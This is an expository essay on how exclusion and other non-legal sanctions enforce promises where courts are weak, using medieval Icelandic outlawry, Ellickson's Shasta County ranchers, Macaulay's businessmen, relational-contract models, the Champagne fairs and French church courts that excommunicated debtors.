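# Non-legal sanctions: how exclusion enforces commitments where courts are weak

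## What non-legal sanctions are and when people rely on them

A non-legal sanction is a penalty, enforceable without state force, for breaking a promise. For example, a customer may take the next order away from a careless supplier, or a trade association may expel a member who ignores its rulings. Merchants, churches and governments have long relied on such penalties, mostly where courts could not help them. These penalties are also relevant to recent promises, such as those AI companies make about safety.

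Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no officials to enforce the courts' judgments. Settlers, most of them Norwegian, occupied the island between about 870 and 930. From 930 a national assembly, the Allthing, met each June to make law and hear lawsuits, and an officer called the Lawspeaker recited a third of the laws from memory every year. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) describes a legal system with no police, public prosecutors or prisons. A victim who wanted redress had to bring the case himself, and if he won, the court left him and his neighbours to enforce the judgment.

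The penalties escalated. For a petty offence the court imposed a fine of three marks. A man who did not pay became a "lesser" outlaw, which meant three years of banishment and the loss of his property. If he stayed in the country anyway, he became a "full" outlaw, exiled for life and legally dead. Anyone could kill him without penalty, and his prosecutor had a duty to do so. Anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too.

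So an unpaid fine could end in a killing. Exclusion is often gentler than force, but a person whom nobody may house and no law protects is an easy target, and the Icelandic rules depended on that. Killing even an outlaw was dangerous, and most people were reluctant to try it. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that it was still safer than a blood feud, because a court judgment helped the winner gather support and isolate his enemy. Some Icelanders feuded anyway. Modern anarchists have taken an interest in the island as an example of order without a state. Gogłoza criticises that reading in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, though he too describes the enforcement as private.

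### Commitment, sanction and exclusion

A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct that the promiser may later gain by breaking. For example, a merchant who has been paid in advance would be richer if he kept both the money and the goods. Sanctions are needed only where such a temptation could arise, and they have to outweigh it.

*Exclusion* means refusing someone dealings, membership or access. It is the most common non-legal sanction. Hathaway and Shapiro call it "outcasting" when it is used to enforce law. Private violence is also a non-legal sanction, since no state carries it out.

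The line between legal and non-legal sanctions is a matter of degree, because sanctions range from formal rulings to private decisions. The term "non-legal" fits poorly when a body hears both sides and decides by rules, as did the Icelandic court that pronounced outlawry under a national code and the church courts that excommunicated debtors. Arbitrators, the private judges whom traders choose to settle their disputes, work the same way. At the other extreme, an annoyed customer may silently stop ordering, without a hearing or any rules. But even the most court-like of these bodies rely on people outside the state to carry out the punishment.

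### How courts can be weak

A cheated party has stronger remedies where courts work. Like non-legal sanctions, legal ones escalate, and state employees enforce the most severe. A court can order damages, which is money to make up for the loss. If the losing party does not pay, officers can seize his property, and a person who defies the court or commits fraud may go to prison.

Legal enforcement can fail a cheated party for several reasons. The simplest is that there is no court, or that there is a court but no one to enforce its orders, as in Iceland.

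A court may also be too slow or too expensive for the dispute. Macaulay (1963) reported in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* that an American manufacturer that sued had to pay for lawyers and for travel to a trial in another city, while its managers and engineers lost days of work. The winner might get "vindication but not much money", and the suit often ended the relationship between the two firms because an accusation of breach carries overtones of bad faith.

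Courts are also of little help when a breach is hard to prove. Both parties may know that one of them did a poor job, while neither has evidence that would convince a judge. Manufacturers have this problem less often than most people, since a buyer can usually test a machine part against its specification. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether someone kept a promise to take care or to make their best effort.

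The last weakness is that a court, as part of a state, may have no power over a foreign government or the head of its own. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson concluded that law cannot be enforced against those who govern, because there is "no sovereign above the sovereign". Hathaway and Shapiro think this goes too far, citing Richard Nixon as a counterexample. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the Watergate tapes, and he did. Had he refused, perhaps nobody would have removed him from office by force. But Congress could have impeached him, and they think he could not have borne the disgrace of trying to stay in office after that. If they are right, a court without force behind it can still secure compliance when the losing party would lose his position and good name by refusing.

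### Businessmen who did not sue

People also avoid courts that work. Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and many made machinery. He warned that the error from such a sample "may be considerable", and some interviews were half-hour brush-offs, but the answers pointed strongly to businessmen avoiding the courts.

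Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller's expenses and lost profit. Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about this, and all of them expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales people he asked said that they often had to accept such cancellations. He also asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about lawsuits, and none had taken part in a contract case that went through trial. Some firms did not bother to make their agreements binding. One maker of printed packaging checked its files for sample days in four years and found that in 60 to 75 per cent of orders the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract.

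These deals held together partly because of a norm against backing out and partly because firms feared losing business and reputation. Lost business was the most obvious risk, since unhappy customers do not reorder. Some buyers sent their suppliers report cards with grades that went to top management. Damage to a firm's reputation extended the penalty beyond the two firms in the deal. Slow payers risked a bad report from a credit-rating service, and purchasing agents swapped stories about poor suppliers at association meetings and in country clubs.

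A large down payment discouraged the buyer from walking away, because he would forfeit it. A buyer could also withhold payment until he was satisfied with the goods. The threat of losing access to a seller mattered when the seller owned an exclusive process or was one of the few firms able to work to the buyer's tolerances. Loss of membership, the penalty imposed on outlaws, rarely comes up in the interviews, because these firms could trade without belonging to any group.

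These sanctions did not affect everyone equally. Car manufacturers wrote contracts that gave their parts suppliers few or no legal rights, and the suppliers accepted them. A firm that needs its customer more than the customer needs it can make few credible threats, whether legal or non-legal.

Macaulay found that the business contract cases that most often reached the appeal courts were brought by dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had cancelled. A former Plymouth dealer still had a showroom lease and tools that fitted no other make, but no more Plymouths to sell. He had no future business with the manufacturer for a lawsuit to jeopardize. He also had none to withhold, so a lawsuit was his only way of hurting the company.

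Macaulay allowed that legal rights could influence disputes that never reached court, even when nobody mentioned those rights, since it makes a difference whether one is demanding a right or begging a favour. His interviews therefore support only the claim that, in a country where courts are available, firms that expect to trade again can settle most quarrels without them.

### Ranchers who shot cows

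Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found something similar among people with far less money at stake. The economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. If bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the same arrangement for herds and fences whichever of them the law made pay. Ellickson went to Shasta County, in rural northern California, to see how real neighbours dealt with stray cattle. Most of the county was "open range", where cattle owners did not have to pay for accidental trespass on unfenced land. The county board could "close" the range in an area and make owners pay.

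In 73 interviews, most of them in 1982, Ellickson found that this distinction made no difference to how people settled a trespass. Nearly everyone held that owners are responsible for their animals, on open and closed range alike. Even most lawyers and insurance adjusters did not know which areas were open and which were closed. Ellickson concluded that Coase's story had the right result for the wrong reason. The law made no difference because it was hard to learn and expensive to use, while neighbours who would share fences, water and a volunteer fire department for years to come had easier ways of getting even.

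Landowners put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of them. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to a neighbour's cattle. He turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. When an account fell too far out of balance, people responded first with gossip and then with threats. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime in California. Lawsuits were the last resort, and in most years nobody filed one in the county over straying livestock.

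The system worked poorly against a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis let his herds roam and did not care what the owners of nearby smallholdings said about him. They complained to the county Cattlemen's Association, thinking he would care about the opinion of other big ranchers, but he did not. The association's president thought this was because Ellis had lived in the county for only a decade. Eventually a neighbour, Doug Heinz, seized three of Ellis's cattle, fed them for three months and sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for $11,500, claiming that Heinz had shot two of his cows. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid.

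Political pressure also backed up the gossip. A county supervisor told Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence. Cattlemen took such threats seriously because closure weakened their legal position when a car hit a cow. Law therefore had some influence in the county, even though it was irrelevant to ordinary trespass disputes. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book that grew out of the study, notes that Ellickson sometimes suggests that law affects informal order.

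### Five questions to ask of any exclusion

Whether an exclusion will hold anyone to a commitment depends on the answers to five questions.

1. *Who learns of the breach?* Tom Hailey, another Shasta landowner, found a newcomer's cattle on his land, and the newcomer behaved as if they had wandered in. Only when Hailey came across a salt block, which someone must have carried there to feed them, did he conclude that the man was lying. Most breaches leave no salt block, and people who never hear of a breach cannot punish it.

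2. *Who decides?* An Icelandic court heard a case before anyone became an outlaw. In Shasta County the victim judged his own cause. Heinz called the story about the two dead cows "100 percent lies", and there was nobody short of a court to say which of them was right.

3. *Who carries out the exclusion, and why?* To shun a wrongdoer is to give up a customer or a useful neighbour, and people who have suffered no harm themselves may prefer not to. Iceland dealt with this from both sides: the winning plaintiff took a share of the outlaw's property, and bystanders who helped the outlaw faced outlawry.

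4. *What can the excluded party do instead?* Few Icelanders could survive alone in a harsh country with little to spare. Ellis could go on running cattle without anybody's good opinion.

5. *How does the excluded party get back in?* Someone with no way back has little reason to behave any better. One Shasta resident spread word that a cattleman had been rude when he came to collect his strays, and an apology followed. In Iceland, lesser outlawry ran out after three years. An outlaw could also earn a full reprieve by killing three others.

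## When the threat of lost business is enough to keep a promise

A supplier who has been paid for good cloth could deliver bad cloth and keep the difference. He gains once, but some of his customers may then leave, and he loses what he would have earned from them while they stay away. The threat of lost business is enough to keep him honest when the present value of that loss is at least as large as the gain.

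### The basic condition

Let g be the supplier's gain from cheating, and v what he earns per period from each partner he deals with honestly. When a partner leaves, the supplier can put the freed time and goods to another use, his *outside option*, which earns him u per period. Each lost partner therefore costs him v − u per period.

Future income is worth less than income today. The *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's income is worth now. It is low for a trader who is impatient, who trades rarely or whose business may soon close. A loss of v − u in every future period is worth d(v − u) for the next period, d²(v − u) for the one after, and so on, which adds up to (v − u) × d/(1 − d). If the breach comes to light with probability p, and n partners then withdraw for good, the promise holds when

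g ≤ p × n × (v − u) × d/(1 − d)

Suppose that a cheat gains 100, each partner is worth 10 per period to him, his outside option is worth nothing and d is 0.9. Then d/(1 − d) is 9, and he loses 90 if one partner leaves. *Bilateral punishment*, in which only the cheated party stops dealing with him, therefore does not deter him. *Multilateral punishment*, in which others join in, can deter him, because he loses 270 in total if two more partners leave.

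| Partners who withdraw (n) | Chance of detection (p) | Outside option (u) | Expected loss | Enough to deter a gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 270 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 81 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 81 | No |

Because the terms multiply, the threat can fail if just one of them is weak. Even with three partners ready to leave, it fails if the chance of detection drops below about 37 per cent or the outside option rises above about 6.3.

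Extra partners also help only if the supplier has to cheat them one at a time. If he can cheat all three on the same day, he gains 300 and loses 270.

The condition assumes that the other two customers will leave a supplier who never harmed them, and that nobody will ever take him back. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the two-party case already has its own difficulties.

### Agreements between two parties

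A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the basic rule for agreements in which no outsider intervenes: each party stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

This leaves open where the value of continued business comes from. Competition tends to push profits down, and a firm that earns no more from its customers than it could earn elsewhere has nothing to lose if they leave. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined this problem for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge before they buy. To make the threat as strong as they could, they assumed that buyers talk to each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the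 next period, and that a disgraced firm cannot start again under a new name. Even so, firms always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only covers their costs.

Customers can keep the firm honest by paying more than a good hamburger costs to make. Suppose a good one costs $4.00 to make and a bad one $2.20. At a price of $4.00, an honest firm makes no profit, so it does better to serve the bad one and keep $1.80. At $4.20, the firm still gains $1.80 by cheating a regular customer, but it loses the 20 cents it would have earned on each of his later purchases. With d at 0.9, those lost profits are also worth $1.80 today, so any higher price makes honesty the better choice. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 20 cents to "protection money".

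The hamburger example holds sales constant, but in Klein and Leffler's model a firm that cheats also sells more while it can. A premium high enough to deter cheating still nearly always exists. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it exists as long as cheating would not lead the firm to expand its output by more than 20 times. The premium has to be larger when interest rates are high or when news of cheating spreads poorly among customers. Sometimes the premium exceeds what good quality is worth to buyers, and then only the poor version gets made.

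High profits should attract new firms, but these firms cannot compete by cutting prices, because informed buyers know that a firm charging less than $4.20 will cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless to them if their customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one store. This spending uses up the extra profit without weakening the threat of lost business, since a firm that cheats loses the return on its investment. Klein and Leffler call this investment brand-name capital and liken it to collateral. They also use it to explain why firms advertise. The expense of advertising, more than its content, shows buyers that the firm is earning a premium and would lose it by cheating.

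A franchiser can get collateral from a franchisee by owning the land under the shop, because the fixtures the franchisee installs there lose their value to him if the franchiser ends the deal. This exposes the franchisee to cheating by the franchiser, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge. The Plymouth dealer in Macaulay's study lost collateral of this kind when he was left with a lease and useless tools.

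Paying a premium is a costly way to ensure honesty. In a review of the theory of incomplete contracts, MacLeod finds that repeat purchase is generally not the most efficient arrangement, and that performance pay and better law can often raise total output.

#### When formal contracts help or hurt

Better law can also destroy an informal promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied firms that use a formal contract to tie some pay to things a court could verify, such as units sold, and informally promise a bonus based on the boss's judgment of the rest of the work. If the formal contract is good enough, a firm that broke its word would still do too well under that contract for any informal promise to survive. This is true even of a promise that would have worked perfectly on its own.

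In the terms used above, the formal contract raises u. Suppose a firm owes a bonus of 50 and the informal relationship is worth 10 per period to it, or 90 in total, so it pays. If a new formal contract guarantees the firm 5 per period even after the worker stops trusting it, breaking the promise costs only 45, and the firm keeps the bonus. The result reverses if the formal contract also makes the relationship more productive. With v at 12 and u at 5, the loss is 63, and the firm pays again. Baker and his co-authors found both outcomes possible. Court enforcement helps when it raises v by more than u. Miller, Olsen and Watson, in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, also explored how outside enforcement and self-enforcement can complement each other.

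The same limit on credible promises shapes informal agreements. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that these agreements can often take a simple form that stays the same every period. Where one side cannot observe the other's effort, the best agreement has two levels of pay. A firm cannot credibly promise a bonus larger than the relationship is worth to it, so it gets the most effort by paying that maximum for results above some standard and no bonus for results below it.

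These models mostly assume that each side knows how much the other stands to lose. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) instead assumes that only the employer knows how good her alternatives are. If she sets the terms, she has a reason to understate them, because a worker who thinks she needs him will believe her promise of a large bonus, which she can then refuse to pay. If the worker sets the terms, the employer prefers to exaggerate her alternatives so that he demands less.

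### Communities and strangers

Many traders rarely meet the same partner twice, so a cheated trader has little future business to withhold. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed that strangers can still keep each other honest if they know enough about each other's conduct.

They used a standard game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two traders who are both honest earn 1 each, and two who both cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, he earns more than 1, say 3, and his victim loses money, say 2. If the traders meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

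Now suppose the traders meet new partners every round and follow a simple rule. Each trader is honest unless his partner broke the rule in the previous round, in which case he cheats the partner, who must accept it. A cheat gains 2 today. In the next round he loses 2 instead of earning 1, so the penalty is 3. The rule holds if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. At that level, accepting the punishment is also worthwhile for the wrongdoer, because resisting would bring another round of it.

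The threat of lost business works only if every trader knows how his partner behaved last time, and a merchant trading far from home could hardly find that out by himself. Milgrom and his co-authors considered the opposite extreme, in which two endless lines of traders pass each other. No two people meet twice and nobody hears how anyone else has behaved, so everyone cheats every time.

Michihiro Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), found that a community can enforce honest trade even if each member knows only his own experience. Suppose a trader who has been cheated begins to cheat everyone he meets, and his victims do the same. The cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. If the community is small enough, fear of setting off this contagion can keep everyone honest. But a single mistake also sets it off, and Kandori called such systems "brittle"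 in earlier work that Milgrom and colleagues cite. Glenn Ellison was more optimistic in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). If traders can all see some random public event and use it as a signal to stop punishing, honest trade can recover, and a small amount of error does little harm.

As a community grows, the number of people who could punish a cheat (n) rises, but the chance that any one of them hears about him (p) falls. He can expect to lose p times n partners. In the numerical example, he loses 270 if he has three partners who always find out, but only 72 if he has forty who each have a 2 per cent chance of finding out. Avinash Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) models this problem with distant partners who are more profitable but less likely to hear about cheating. In the model, everyone is honest only if the community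 is small enough. Growth beyond that size can make traders less honest even with people nearby, because they meet them less often.

### How the law merchant is supposed to work

Milgrom and his co-authors proposed that a community too large for gossip can rely on a judge who has no power to make anyone pay. They called him the law merchant, after the commercial customs of medieval Europe. He keeps a list of people who have not paid the judgments against them. Each round of trade goes as follows.

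1. Before dealing, each trader can pay the judge a fee to ask whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders deal, honestly or not.
3. A trader who has been a victim can complain, at his own expense, but only if he paid for the query in the first step.
4. The judge, who in the basic model never errs, awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the debt permanently.

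Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who skipped the query. Self-interest sustains the system only if damages fall within a certain range. They must cost the cheat at least as much as he gained, or he would cheat and pay. The victim must receive at least what his complaint cost him, or he would not complain and the judge would never learn of the breach. But damages must not cost the cheat more than his future trade is worth, or he would leave rather than pay. This upper limit is the basic condition with the query fee subtracted from v.

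One numerical example is deliberately harsh. Honest trade earns 1 per round and cheating earns 7. A query costs a third of an honest trader's profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth two-thirds times 9, or 6. Damages of 6 cancel the cheat's extra gain and leave the victim with 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. Honest trade survives under these conditions, but it would not if the discount factor were any lower or any of the costs higher.

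The query rule gives each trader a reason to check his partner's record. Checking also protects other traders, because it makes cheating less profitable, so without the rule traders might leave it to each other. Under the rule, a trader who skips the query loses his right to complain, and his partner can cheat him without being punished. Query fees also pay the judge when everyone behaves and nobody pays for a complaint or damages.

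A judge who controls traders' reputations can abuse that power. Milgrom and his co-authors considered a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. They found that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time. Refusing loses a trader one round of business, but paying leaves him with no future business worth protecting, so his best plan after giving in is to cheat his next partner and disappear. Refusing even a tiny bribe is the better choice only if cheating is not too profitable. In the harsh case, the limit on the gain from cheating is about 6.3 and the actual gain is 7, so that system can deter cheating but not extortion.

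They did not solve the opposite problem, which they thought the hardest, of a trader who bribes the judge to hide a real debt.

### The dispute over the Champagne fairs

The model drew on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European long-distance trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns in what is now north-eastern France. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. Many deals were promises to deliver or pay later, when the other party might be in another country. Milgrom and his co-authors argued that merchants there traded "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts".

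Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, disagree. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and foreign merchants could use most of them. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, who were state officials and not the private judges Milgrom and his co-authors had taken them for. By the 1260s the wardens could seize goods, impose fines and imprison debtors, and litigants could appeal their decisions to higher courts. Town and church courts competed for the same business. One priory had jurisdiction at Provins for a single week each autumn, and its court was so popular with merchants that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day.

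Charters, appeals and records of particular cases are strong evidence that these were public courts. Milgrom and his co-authors had already allowed that the judge "might be a local official", and they described the fairs as controlling entry and locking up cheats. They also presented the model as a simplification that fitted no one place exactly. The objection therefore doesn't affect their mathematics, but the fairs are no longer evidence that private judges and boycotts are enough to enforce promises.

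Edwards and Ogilvie also reject a second account, by the economic historian Avner Greif, in which communities of merchants kept their own members honest because outsiders would retaliate against all of them for one member's default. A similar sanction did exist after 1260. If a debtor left Champagne, the wardens wrote to the authorities wherever he was, asking them to make him pay. After at least three letters, they could threaten a *fair-ban*, which excluded all the merchants under that authority. In one case, a Florentine in London owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. When London's mayor decided that there was no debt, the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London rather than those of Florence. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that one state's courts used the ban to put pressure on another's, and that it had little to do with merchant communities.

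The threat of exclusion from the fairs was unreliable. London stalled the fair wardens for seven years over one request, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban.

The fairs had flourished for about 80 years before anyone used such bans to collect merchants' debts. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors paid because the courts could seize them if they returned, and staying away meant giving up the best market in Europe. Their explanation still relies on lost business, but the debtor stays away because he fears the court, so other merchants need not know about him or agree to boycott him.

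The threat of a ban from a market is weaker when merchants have less to gain by trading there. In 1285 Champagne came under the French crown, which later arrested Flemish merchants and extorted money from Italian ones. Tax revenue from five of the Champagne fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and about 1,760 around 1310, by which time merchants had much less to lose from a ban.

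### Why others would join in

When a debtor stays away from a court, no one else has to punish him, but a boycott requires other people to act. If the two unharmed customers in the numerical example also earn 10 per period from the supplier and cannot replace him, leaving him costs each of them 90. They therefore need an *incentive to punish*, which is a reason to join a boycott that loses them business.

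One possible reason is that the community punishes those who fail to punish. A merchant who deals with a cheat becomes an outcast himself, as did Icelanders who sheltered an outlaw. In theory, this can continue indefinitely, with each punisher watched by another. But people would have to know who dealt with whom and whether those who dealt with a cheat knew about the breach, which is much more information than they need to avoid a cheat themselves.

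The law-merchant model explains more simply why traders refuse to deal with a cheat. A trader with an unpaid judgment has already lost his future business, so he has no reason to be honest with anyone, and avoiding him is ordinary caution. Exclusion works well when he could cheat anyone who deals with him, but badly when partners can protect themselves by demanding cash or inspecting the goods. Even in Klein and Leffler's model, where word of cheating reaches every buyer, buyers shun a notorious firm only for products whose quality they cannot check beforehand.

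State enforcement has the same difficulty, because police officers and judges also need reasons to do their jobs. Watson writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". For convenience, models of contracts usually leave out the motives of third parties, but a boycott depends on those motives.

### The temptation to forgive

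After a breach, the victim and the cheat both lose money for as long as they refuse to deal with each other, so both could gain by agreeing to resume trade. If the cheat foresees this, the threat of lost business deters him much less. In the example, the supplier gains 100 by cheating. He loses about 270 if his three partners never deal with him again, but only about 51 if they take him back after two periods.

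The partners can solve this by charging for readmission. Suppose all three will take the supplier back once he pays a penalty of 150. That is more than he gained by cheating, so he would have done better to be honest. He will still pay, because staying out would cost him 270. Any penalty between 100 and 270 would do. Damages in the law-merchant model work this way, and they also give the victim a reason to report the breach. A permanent ban is a harsher threat, but partners who want his business back have a reason to lift it.

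### Mistakes and false accusations

Exclusion also goes wrong when people cannot tell a cheat from an honest trader who was unlucky or whose rival lied about him. A trader who may be expelled anyway has less reason to behave. Suppose partners always catch a cheat, but also have a one-in-ten chance each period of wrongly expelling an honest supplier for good. The cost of cheating falls from 270 to about 128, because honesty no longer fully protects his place in the market and because that place is worth less. At one chance in five, the cost falls to about 77, which is less than he gains by cheating, so he cheats.

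Demanding more proof protects the innocent but lets more cheats escape, which lowers p. Forgiving everyone would leave nobody with a reason to be honest. In an earlier version of his paper, Levin (2000) showed that when one side judges performance privately, some relationships may have to end even though both sides have followed the agreement, because the risk of a break-up makes the agreement hold.

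A judge who hears both sides can reduce these errors, which is a large part of what the law merchant contributes. But when the judge makes a mistake, it reaches everyone at once, whereas gossip spreads gradually.

### The last-period problem

A threat to withhold future business does not work against someone who has none to lose, which is known as the *last-period problem*. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to keep it honest in its final period. Buyers expect it to cheat, so they pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so high-quality goods never reach the market.

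The argument depends on everybody knowing a date by which the firm will be gone. If they know only that it will close some day, the threat can still work, though some unlucky buyers will deal with a firm in its last period. The risk of closure acts like a lower discount factor. If the supplier in the example has a one-in-five chance of going out of business each period, d falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and losing all three partners costs him about 77. A one-in-five chance of wrongful expulsion gives the same figure, because in both cases he may lose the business however he behaves.

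A firm can become untrustworthy even if its character and its promises stay the same. Klein and Leffler found that buyers can trust a growing firm for a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to lose. A firm with shrinking sales has to charge a larger premium, when its customers are probably least willing to pay it. A deposit, or anything else the firm has already handed over, can still make it keep its promises, because the firm can lose it even in its last period of business.

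## Church courts that excommunicated debtors, 1300 to 1600

From the late thirteenth century to the sixteenth, a creditor in northern France could ask a church court to excommunicate a debtor. An excommunicated person could not take communion, go to confession or marry. If he died in that state, the Church could refuse him burial in consecrated ground. Church lawyers held that only God could damn anyone, but the debtor still had good reason to worry. This threat grew stronger as he neared death, unlike the threat of lost business, which weakens as a trader nears the end of his career.

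People needed a way to enforce small debts because they bought so much on credit. In *Credit in the Body of Christ (Northern France, 1300-1600)*, the historian Tyler Lange (2013) describes towns and villages where small coins were scarce. Households ran up accounts with the baker and the alewife, settled them a few times a year and often wrote nothing down. Nearly everyone was both a creditor and a debtor at once.

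Bishops, archdeacons and some abbeys ran courts that had authority over oaths. In England, these courts treated an unpaid debt as a broken promise and heard the case as "breach of faith". Robb (2021), in *Contract and Trust in Fifteenth-Century Church Courts*, describes a Yorkshire case from 1465 in which John Papedy had given his creditor his right hand in front of witnesses and sworn to repay 12 shillings. The two men had also signed a written agreement, but apparently nobody produced it in court. The case depended on what the witnesses remembered of the oath.

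### From an unpaid bill to a shunned family

Suppose a Parisian around 1500 owed his baker 5 sous. A building labourer then earned about 2 sous 6 deniers a day, with 12 deniers to the sou, so the debt was about two days' pay.

The baker told an officer of the court that the debt was unpaid, and did not need a written contract. The court charged about 4 deniers to send a summoner, who told the debtor to appear, usually only once and by word of mouth. Summoners in Paris worked from scraps of parchment five centimetres long that gave little more than the names, a street and a day.

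A debtor who came to court and admitted the debt could get time to pay. In 1477 a ploughman called Jacques Jolin admitted owing a Paris priest about 12 francs for loans made over the previous two years. He promised to repay most of it in instalments of 40 sous, on pain of excommunication.

If the debtor stayed away, the court excommunicated him automatically, without examining the claim, and a clerk added his name to a register. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, church law formally required fair warning, a chance to answer and a written sentence that gave the cause, and it forbade courts to excommunicate a poor man because he could not pay. But because the court was punishing the debtor's absence, it did not have to establish whether he was poor, or even whether he had heard the summoner.

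The penalty then grew in stages. At Saint-Brieuc in Brittany, rules from about 1529 set a timetable. In a minor case, probably one under 10 sous, the court excommunicated the debtor after eight days. If he still held out, it "aggravated" the sentence ten days later and "reaggravated" it ten days after that. After another ten days, less than six weeks into the process, it barred his family and any tenants from church.

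A collection of model letters from the abbey of Corbie in Picardy, dated 1474, gives the wording for a similar escalation. In the first letter, the official told the parish priest to announce that a man had been excommunicated for debt at the request of a named creditor. Next, the priest had to repeat the announcement at every service, with bells ringing and candles put out. If that failed, the priest had to forbid his parishioners to greet the debtor, to eat, drink, talk, work or trade with him, or to share the village oven and mill with him. Anyone who knowingly disobeyed risked excommunication too. A fourth letter extended the ban to the debtor's family. The last, headed "be they ruined", ordered the clergy to lie face down during the denunciation and tradesmen not to deal with the household.

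Some dioceses went further. At Périgueux, the person who had asked for the excommunication paid to have a coffin brought to the church door. The priest and his two assistants sang a psalm of cursing, burned the coffin and threw stones at it. Under general church law, anyone who remained excommunicated for a year could also be prosecuted as a suspected heretic.

### The price of getting back in

A debtor returned to the Church by satisfying his creditor. The church lawyer Guillaume Durand wrote in about 1271 that "satisfaction is whatever the creditor shall wish", so the two could agree on a delay or a smaller sum. In June 1387 Christophe d'Auxerre, who owed more than 4 francs, came to the bishop's court in Paris with a payment plan and bought a conditional absolution for 12 deniers. A debtor who had no other way to satisfy his creditors could surrender all his property, but they kept a claim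 on whatever he earned later.

The debtor also had to pay for his absolution. Lange puts the Paris fee in 1494 at 4 sous in one passage and 2 sous in another. Either is high for a debt of 5 sous. The creditor could start the process for 4 deniers, while the debtor paid at least six times as much to end it. In the Dauphiné, in south-eastern France, legal costs could double a debt. The absolution fee went to the court, so unlike damages it did not compensate the creditor for the delay.

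The threat of excommunication was often enough to make a debtor pay. In July 1385 a Parisian called Agnesot won 2 francs from a cleric, Jean Sassier, who had called her a whore. In August she paid for a formal warning that he could be excommunicated if he did not pay. He promised to pay but didn't, so she asked the court to excommunicate him. The official gave him a week, and on 26 September she confirmed that she had her money. She had spent 20 deniers. Sassier would not appear in a register of excommunicates because he paid in time, so the registers leave out the procedure's clearest successes.

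### What Lange's registers count

Lange studied the registers of three courts: the archdeacons' courts at Chartres and Paris, and the court of the abbess of Montivilliers, near the mouth of the Seine. Lange's later book (2016) analyses more than 11,000 excommunications between 1380 and 1530. The sums below are in the money of Tours, worth a fifth less than the money of Paris, so the Paris median of 5 sous appears as 6.25 sous.

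| Court | Years | Median debt (sous) | Average debt (sous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartres | 1380–1434 | 10 | 25 |
| Paris | 1426–1439 | 6.25 | 9.4 |
| Montivilliers | 1499–1530 | 30 | 71.5 |

The Paris register has 3,069 entries, but few state a sum, so its median is the least reliable of the three. In 62 per cent of the entries, the only reason given is that the person failed to appear. Lange thinks most of these cases concerned unpaid debts, and records from other courts support his view. At Beauvais in the 1480s, 176 of the 191 excommunications with a stated cause were for debt, and at Corbie in 1531 the figure was 116 out of 142. But people also ignored summonses over insults and sexual offences, and the Paris clerks did not record what these summonses were for.

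The court's own officers also had people excommunicated, as bakers and neighbours did. By Lange's count, the prosecutor alone obtained 599 of the excommunications and the receiver of fines another 130. Together with the busiest of the other officers, they obtained about 1,100, more than a third of the total. Some of these were punishments for moral offences. The court's staff probably obtained many of the others to collect their own fees, since they seem to have served summonses on credit.

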